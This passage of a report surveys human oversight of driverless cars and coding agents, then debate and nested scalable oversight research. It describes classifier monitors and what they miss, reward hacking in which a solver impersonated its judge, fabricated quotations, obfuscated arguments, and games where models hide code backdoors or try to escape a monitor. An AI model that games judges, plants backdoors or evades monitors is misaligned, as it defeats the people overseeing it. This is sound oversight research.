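The result covers the cars and the remote assistants together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Most of the benefit probably comes from the software, since the assistants play no part in avoiding sudden collisions. The crash figures also leave out much of the harm in the cases above, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late or a car passing a school bus without hitting anyone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found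 a similar mix of fewer risks from human drivers and new problems for emergency crews.

A reader of Koopman's article asked whether some failures in rare situations might be acceptable in exchange for fewer deaths overall. They would be if the two were inseparable. But Koopman suggested that Waymo could use the apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them, or put safety drivers in the cars, and either would preserve nearly all of the benefit.

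Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused, and the district could not force it to comply. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which does have such power, ordered Waymo in November 2026 to stop driving on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" there. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

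## Developers in charge of many coding agents

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, writes and changes software, runs commands on the developer's computer, and stops when it has finished or needs an answer. A developer can start several agents and leave them working at once. Waymo's remote assistants answer short questions about the scene around a car, whereas developers who direct coding agents get back long stretches of code that can take hours to check.

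Most users don't yet run many agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex use inside and outside OpenAI, measured the largest number of agents each user had running at the same time during a week in June 2026. About two thirds of outside users never ran two together, and most of the rest peaked at two. Among OpenAI's staff, 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point. Employees at the 99th percentile got about 71 hours of agent work a day, roughly equal to three agents working around the clock. OpenAI's staff aren't typical, because they have unusually easy access to these tools, but others may come to work the same way.

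The tasks are also getting longer. The study estimates that 2.1% of individual users gave Codex a task that would take an experienced person at least eight hours in December 2025, rising to 25.6% in May 2026. According to the fan-out formula, each person should be able to run more agents if the agents work longer without attention. But a longer task usually leaves more to read, so the interaction time grows too.

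Suppose an agent works for 45 minutes and writes 900 lines of code. A developer who reads ten lines a minute needs 90 minutes to check them, which gives a fan-out (the number of agents one developer can run) of 1.5. If the developer instead spends five minutes looking at test results, the fan-out for the same agent is 10. Fan-out therefore depends largely on how much of the agents' work the developer is willing to leave unread.

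### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each command or change to a file, unless the user turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

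Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners who are asked to approve every step can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. Better performance also seems to justify some of the extra freedom. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

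The same figures could also mean that people are overseeing less. Experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and nobody knows how many of those they were watching. An interruption also doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. In 32% of cases people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people stopped the agent because they already had enough help. Among companies that build their own products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

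It is also unclear how much using the agent changed people's trust in it. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so someone with 750 sessions by early 2026 must have averaged around five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

The interruption rate can't answer the question because it measures how often people stepped in, not how often they should have. Finding that out requires testing them with a danger that the tester already knows about.

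### Approval fatigue and auto mode

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and the frequency of the requests led to approval fatigue, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the acceptance rate at 97%.

Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Reviewing a plan takes one decision about a whole job, much as the OFFSET commander could check the eight tactics before launch, whereas permission prompts can require hundreds of small decisions a day. Users may, however, reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

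Anthropic then had a research company test 1,053 paid professionals on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one of the permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The professionals refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Requiring the testers' approval as well would therefore have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

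The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no real consequences, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Even so, careful developers would have to be several times better than these testers to match the automatic check.

The check is part of auto mode, a setting in which a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions, replaces most of the prompts. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check. For other actions, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty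 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Actions tested | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff use | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Allowed a harmful action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed a harmful action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

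The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also increases the number of harmful actions that get through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came only from actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. On artificial attacks devised by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

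Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks turned off, so for many users auto mode did not replace careful approval. Anthropic acknowledged that the original version was arguably a step backwards for someone who examined every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

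Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Without the prompts, developers make fewer decisions while the agents work but have more finished code to review afterwards. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to accept before they become part of a program.

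### How developers check the work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee their agents. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft.

Developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and broke large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Those who did mostly glanced at its activity or noticed that it was taking unusually long.

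The developers put more effort into reviewing the finished code, but found this hard because they had not written it. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again in case it had altered something else.

To save time, developers often treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can easily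 make the same mistake.

Developers reviewed code more strictly when more depended on it. One said of serious work on a larger system, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. It is sensible to review the most important code most closely, provided that developers don't later turn the prototype into the product.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but they did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it safer not to watch them. An agent that works alone for hours can build a great deal on an early mistake before anyone reviews the work.

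### One person per pull request

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) studied 25,264 pull requests made by agents between May and July 2025 in 2,361 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. The paper reports that the same person reviewed the agent's work and committed code to it in 78.9% of them, though the count it gives, 19,488, is closer to 77% of the total. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and added no code.

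Software teams often have someone other than the author review a change, because authors tend to overlook their own mistakes. A developer who chose the agent's task and helped with the code is close to being an author. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer should not benefit when the work is approved, and a lone developer who wants the feature finished can't meet that condition.

The typical project had only one or two pull requests by agents in the three months, so the finding doesn't mean that agents were overwhelming their reviewers. Raida and Hou identified people partly from account names, so they may have counted some agents' work as a person's if the agent used that person's account.

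Review has since become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) sampled projects that already used agents. In those projects, the share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the share for people's pull requests. The median time before someone accepted an agent's work rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

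The reviewer of an agent's code may be another agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found reviews on 71% of agents' pull requests, but 57.6% of those had been reviewed only by agents. These figures imply that a person left a recorded review on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests, though other people may have read the code without commenting. Companies differ in how much authority they give reviewing agents. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but can't approve one, whereas GitHub's reviewing agent can.

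Reviewers don't approve agents' work automatically. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared changes meant to make software faster, and found that someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' changes and 53% of people's in the same projects. Reviewers may be cautious partly because they see a bot's name on the work. In one project, a deletion proposed by a bot account stalled, but the same deletion was accepted under a human author. Reviewers can't apply this caution if agents work through people's accounts, as they did at the financial technology company that *Who Approved This?* examines.

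### The Bun port

Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the Zig version had 535,496 lines of code and the translation took 11 days. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was working for the company at the time.

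Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig code into Rust. Agents then worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory, and other agents checked their conclusions. Sumner read the results, tried the method on three of the 1,448 files, and then applied it to the rest.

Within minutes, the agents were interfering with each other by running commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude add an instruction forbidding those commands, then divided the work among four groups of 16 agents. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. For each agent writing code, at least two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

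The port added over a million lines of code. Reading them all within the 11 days would have meant reading 63 lines a minute around the clock. Sumner instead read the guide and some of the agents' output, and when something went wrong, changed the instructions that had produced the code rather than correcting it by hand. Sumner mainly oversaw the process, while software did most of the code checking.

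Some of that software was more independent of Claude than the rest. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun, except in sections marked as unsafe. Bun's existing tests, which made about a million separate checks of its behaviour, were written in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. The reviewing agents looked for faults that the compiler and the tests might miss. One of them found code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program.

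Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to relying on the tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he asked why tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million lines that no person had reviewed. The objection has merit because Sumner himself justified the port with a long list of bugs that the tests had missed.

Part of the answer is that a port has an unusually clear standard of success, which is that the new program should behave like the old one. The tests could check this quite directly, and the compiler caught many of the errors they missed. But the agents could still have introduced mistakes in behaviour that no test covers. Sumner's main protection against those was review by other agents, which may miss the same mistakes as the agents that wrote the code because they run on the same model.

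In July 2026, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a released copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and concluded that the Rust port of Bun was already working on millions of devices. This is good evidence that the port works for a demanding product, but weaker evidence about the features of Bun that Claude Code doesn't use.

### Tests and sampling instead of reading

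Besides wearing down the overseer's skills, long use of agents could affect the agents themselves, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Companies use people's approvals to judge and train their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful oversight even harder. The experiment with paid testers supports the claim that attention fades during a session, but the effect on training is so far only a prediction.

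Some of their remedies would reduce the number of interruptions. An agent could finish a whole unit of work before presenting it for review, and software could first check anything that doesn't require judgement. Others, such as regular work without AI and limits on long sessions, would keep people capable of reviewing. Companies could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them, much as Anthropic's experiment did. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse the results to monitor their staff.

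Someone who thinks reading code is no longer necessary could object that these remedies preserve the wrong job. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. *Who Approved This?* notes that large companies already check many changes by testing them after submission. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that software suits agents better than most work does because programs can check the results and errors come to light quickly, whereas in law a qualified person has to assess the results.

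The reply works best when the tests don't depend on the agent's understanding of the task. Bun's tests existed before the port, but in everyday work the same agent often writes both the code and the tests. If a shop wants a discount for customers over 65 and the agent takes this to include people who are exactly 65, it may write code that gives them the discount and a test that expects it, so the test will pass. A person could catch the mistake by reading that test, which is much quicker than reading the program, but only if they know what the shop wanted.

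Some faults are also unlikely to be noticed quickly. A program that stores passwords insecurely can run for years without obvious problems, and no test will fail unless someone has written one that checks how passwords are stored.

Carefully reading a random sample of changes can reveal problems that no test covers, but it misses most individual faults. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a week, ten of which contain a serious fault, and a developer reads a random 50 of them. The developer has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one faulty change that week, and an 87% chance over four weeks. By the end of the four weeks, about 38 of the 40 faulty changes will probably have gone into the program unread.

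It therefore makes sense to read every change that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as those to payments or passwords, and sample the rest. This would take far less time than reading everything. But someone still has to decide which changes are dangerous, write tests that match what users need, and recognise faults in the sample. A developer who has stopped reading code may get worse at all three, so Mitchell and colleagues' concern about lost skills applies even to a company that relies mostly on tests.

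## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

Reading every line of code an agent writes helps only if the reader would recognise a mistake. A developer who doesn't know how a program should store passwords could study the code for a month and still approve an unsafe method. Someone checking a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics could likewise miss an error. Hiring experts solves the problem only while some experts understand the work better than the AI system that produced it.

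In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system, as capable as the first, point out the first system's flaws to a person, who then only has to judge between the two. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

### How a debate works

The basic version has five steps:

1. Both AI systems receive the same question.
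2. Each gives an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly as much reward as the loser forgoes.

Debate is mainly a training method. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, systems that practise against each other should learn that honest answers win. A trained system can then answer a question without a debate.

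*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A coding agent submits a large change, and a reviewing agent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding agent defends the value by going through the function step by step. The reviewing agent disputes only one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The coding agent cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing agent replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can quickly look up the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

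The debate stays short because it follows only one line of argument. A debater loses if its opponent refutes any of its claims, however good the others were, and it also loses if it changes its answer. Judges may find these rules unnatural. They also have to avoid deciding too early. In a debate about where to go on holiday, for example, Bali may seem better than Alaska until one debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and then seem better again when the other debater mentions an express passport service.

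### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues used an example about counting prime numbers to show how little a judge may need to check. Suppose one debater, the claimant, says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require the claimant to split its total, so it claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Its opponent disputes the three. The claimant splits them into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the opponent disputes the two. After two more splits, the only remaining question is whether 15 is prime, which the judge can settle by dividing it by 3.

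This took four splits. A range of a million numbers would take about twenty, and doubling the range adds one more. The judge adds a few totals and tests one number, while a full count requires testing every number in the range.

The general result concerns a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. If a single AI system gives this judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can decide questions whose answers are easy to check. With a debate, it can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is determining which player wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both play perfectly.

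The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that even the honest debater may need to simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy. They thought experiments would have to show how well people judge debates, since people tend to favour arguments for what they already believe.

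### Two related proposals

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed, also in 2018, has a person break a hard question into easier ones. To decide whether a bridge design is safe, the person might ask separately about the loads, the materials and the wind. An AI system answers these, the person combines the answers, and the system learns to give the combined answer directly. The improved system can then help with harder questions. Irving and colleagues note that the basic method depends on someone thinking of the right smaller questions. In a debate, by contrast, the opponent gains by finding a weak point in the answer, even one no person would have thought to ask about.

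Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses AI systems to help people rate other AI systems' work. A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate new work, and developers then train an AI system to produce work with high predicted ratings. In the recursive version, people first train assistants on tasks they can rate alone, such as summarising a report. Those assistants then help people rate harder work, and systems trained on the new ratings help them rate work that is harder still. The method doesn't require an opponent to expose an assistant's mistakes, so an early error could carry over into later stages.

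### Debates about hidden stories

The largest early experiment with human judges used science-fiction stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two copies of an AI model a story that the judge could not see. Each copy argued for a different answer to a question about the story over three rounds, with each argument limited to 150 words. Software marked quotations that matched the story exactly, so the judge knew which were real.

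For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest. Others saw only the question and the two possible answers.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With debate, the judges scored nearly as well as people who had read the whole story, who scored 89% in an earlier study. Khan and colleagues selected their 21 human judges from 30 candidates after training, so other people might do worse.

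The researchers also compared debaters by Elo rating, a skill score first used in chess that predicts win rates from the difference between two scores, so a debater rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. AI judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, because skill helped debaters more when they argued for the correct answer. With single advisers, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate. These results support the central claim, at least for questions that a quotation can settle.

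Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debates and with a single adviser. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. In 74% of the wrong judgements with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the important evidence from the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser, although everyday assistants aren't instructed to be wrong half the time.

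Khan and colleagues' judges lacked information rather than ability, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well oversight works as the ability gap widens. A dishonest debater could also have made up a different story if the quotations had not been verified. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, covered more kinds of task, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. Debate again beat the single adviser, which the researchers considered a weak baseline. But when the judge already had all the information, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

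### Newer results with people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on science and technology that few of them knew much about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debate had at most 600 words and no verified quotations. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

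The gain is encouraging because many participants had to give up a false belief. But the study divided 507 people among five experiments, and with only about a hundred in each, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was much higher in the story experiment, probably in large part because the quotations were checked and the judges were selected.

Several judges can be more accurate than one. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Khan and colleagues found that pooling up to six judgements raised accuracy from 88% to 95–98%.

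Results for AI judges conflict. In Carro and colleagues' study, one model's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after reading debates, while another's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. These AI judges judged debated claims correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

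Some evidence also casts doubt on the central claim. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave AI models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders. When people started out unsure, the models were equally persuasive about true and false claims. However, these people heard from only one AI model, and the case for debate depends on an opponent who can reply.

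### Training with a critic

The experiments so far tested debates between models that had not learned from winning or losing them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solver's work. In the other, before the judge decided, a critic argued that the solution was wrong. The same model played both solver and critic.

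Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses (reward hacking). Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that posed as the judge or another participant. With a critic, these tricks did not appear in late training and accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy is probably more useful than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

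The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often made up quotations. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy. Mathematics also has definite answers, but Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell good arguments from merely plausible ones when questions involve values or ambiguous standards.

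### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The challenger in the prime-counting debate could always find the false half because it could count the primes itself. An obfuscated argument breaks a question into parts so hard that an honest opponent can't find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the product of two large primes.

Suppose a debater falsely claims that a thousand-digit number is prime, and no known method could find the number's factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of the ten claims must be false. The opponent can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the opponent can't tell which claim is false. Whichever range the opponent picks, the first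 debater can divide it into ten more.

Here the judge could rely on the quick test, but many false arguments have no such test. The opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent could also say about a correct argument. If the judge accepts this objection, a debater can lose with any correct argument that is complicated, but if the judge rejects it, a debater can win with a false argument by making it complicated. Barnes described this problem in 2020 after it had arisen in actual debates.

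One remedy is to make the debater write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, which would make debate much less efficient.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead made the opponent an estimator. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks an estimate it considers too high or too low and says which. The debate continues with that smaller claim, and in the last round human judgement replaces the estimates. The prover's reward in each round depends on how inconsistent the estimates turn out to be and on whether it was right about the direction of the error.

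Suppose exactly one of a claim's ten parts is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator can reject the overall claim while giving each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten parts again, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from a flaw it can't find. An honest prover that knows all its parts are true can keep pointing to estimates that are too low, and human judgement will eventually support it.

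The proof shows that an honest prover can win, and that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing power. It relies on several assumptions:

- An honest prover has to know the answer to every smaller claim it makes.
- The argument must be stable, so that small doubts about its parts don't greatly change the conclusion. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, most still do after a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. A proof of 100 steps is more fragile, because a 1% doubt about each step is compatible with the whole proof being wrong.
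- Each claim must break into only a few parts at a time. The proven limit on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with every extra part.
- The human judgements at the end have to be correct, and training has to bring both systems close to their best strategies.

Stability matters only for recognising true claims. If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat it if it is false, but it may also lose if it is correct. Rejecting a good plan is usually safer than accepting a bad one, though rejecting a good plan to evacuate a building may cause harm. The original definition of stability contained an error that affected the main theorem, and three additional authors corrected it in the current version, dated July 2026.

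### Human time per decision

In theory, a judge can decide a debate by reading very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's effort by the number of bits (ones and zeros) the judge reads. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. If the calculation has a million simple steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A human judge also has to understand what the disputed step means, which may take much longer than reading it.

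Khan and colleagues' judges spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, including those with a single adviser, an average of more than nine minutes each. At ten minutes per debate, one person could judge about forty in a seven-hour day without breaks. Tired judges would probably make more mistakes, and inattention already played a part in a quarter of the debates that people judged wrongly.

Debates take too long for routine decisions in a large fleet. If 3,000 driverless cars each requested help once an hour, judging a ten-minute debate on each request would occupy 500 people, compared with 25 for thirty-second answers. A car at a junction also couldn't wait ten minutes. A developer whose agents produced 300 permission requests a day would need 50 hours to judge a ten-minute debate on each.

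Debates are more practical for a few serious decisions that can wait. If 30 of the agents' code changes each week affected payments or passwords, the developer could judge debates on all 30 in a total of five hours. The debaters would need limits on what they reveal, because *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters can disclose unwanted information in the transcript. Debates on the eight tactics for the swarm at Fort Campbell would have taken 80 minutes, which is reasonable the day before a mission but far too long once the drones are in the air.

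A debate about a general rule can also cover many decisions. A taxi company could hold a debate on whether its cars may cross junctions without asking anyone when the traffic lights are out. With six judges, the debate would take an hour of human time in total, and its outcome could apply to thousands of crossings. Someone would still have to recognise junctions where the rule doesn't fit.

Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too scarce even for training, and suggested that a model could learn to predict people's verdicts and judge most of the debates. If people judged 5,000 debates at ten minutes each and the trained fleet then made ten million decisions, the human time would average 0.3 seconds per decision. But no person would have looked at any of those decisions, and a mistake the model learned from its human judges could affect all of them.

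## Chains of AI supervisors with a human at the top

When a model judges debates in place of people, one AI system is overseeing others. Some researchers propose extending this into a chain. People first check a system that is weak enough for them to understand. Once they trust it, it oversees a slightly stronger system, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. Each AI overseer is only slightly weaker than the system it oversees, so the people at the top might indirectly control a system far more capable than they are.

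Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call a chain of AI supervisors with a human at the top "nested scalable oversight" and try to estimate how often it would fail. Most earlier arguments for such chains were qualitative. US standards set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as a fatality rate below one per 100,000 hours for aircraft and a core damage rate below one per 10,000 years for nuclear reactors.

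### Guards and Houdinis

Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a game between two AI models. The Guard tries to catch or stop its opponent, the Houdini, which tries to get past it. The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, because a model that is good at detecting deception may be poor at deceiving. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then:

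chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected that as general ability increased, the rating in the game would stay flat while models were too weak to understand the game, rise in a straight line above some threshold, and level off once models played perfectly.

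The slope of the middle part is the number of points a model gains in that game for each point of general ability it gains. With a slope of 2, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 200 points in the game.

Engels and colleagues found all three parts in a simple counting game, which they had models write programs to play. Two players take turns adding a number from one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins. The ratings stopped rising once models had found this strategy.

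### Four oversight games

The main experiments used up to 14 language models in four games. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one secret killer, who removes a player every night. The survivors talk each day and vote on whom to eliminate.

In Debate, the Guard judges a three-round argument between two Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it gives a wrong answer for one particular input but still passes its normal tests. The Guard then reads the code and decides whether it contains a hidden fault.

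Wargames is a role-play set in a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI that tries to gain trust and escape, and another plays the monitor that tries to stop it. In each of five simulated months, both players submit lists of actions, and a third model narrates what happens. At the end, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped.

The researchers fitted lines to the results and calculated how likely a chain would be to succeed if the final system were 400 points more capable than the first Guard. Each estimate uses the number of steps that works best for that game:

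| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest success rate, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a random player would almost never win. Debate's trend is still encouraging, because more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. This held on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, neither side's results changed much.

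These percentages are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. The researchers extended the fitted lines beyond that range and assumed they would not flatten out.

This assumption is especially doubtful for Backdoor Code. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis did better because they produced a working backdoor more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. This improvement has to stop once every backdoor works, so the 10.0% estimate may be too low.

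Other features of the experiment could make the estimates too high. The backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. The Houdinis were ordinary models told to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do it better. Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models far weaker than today's.

The general pattern is probably more useful than the percentages. An oversight method should give the Guard an advantage at the start, and extra ability should help the Guard more than the Houdini. A company could check both before relying on a method.

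### More steps and smaller gaps

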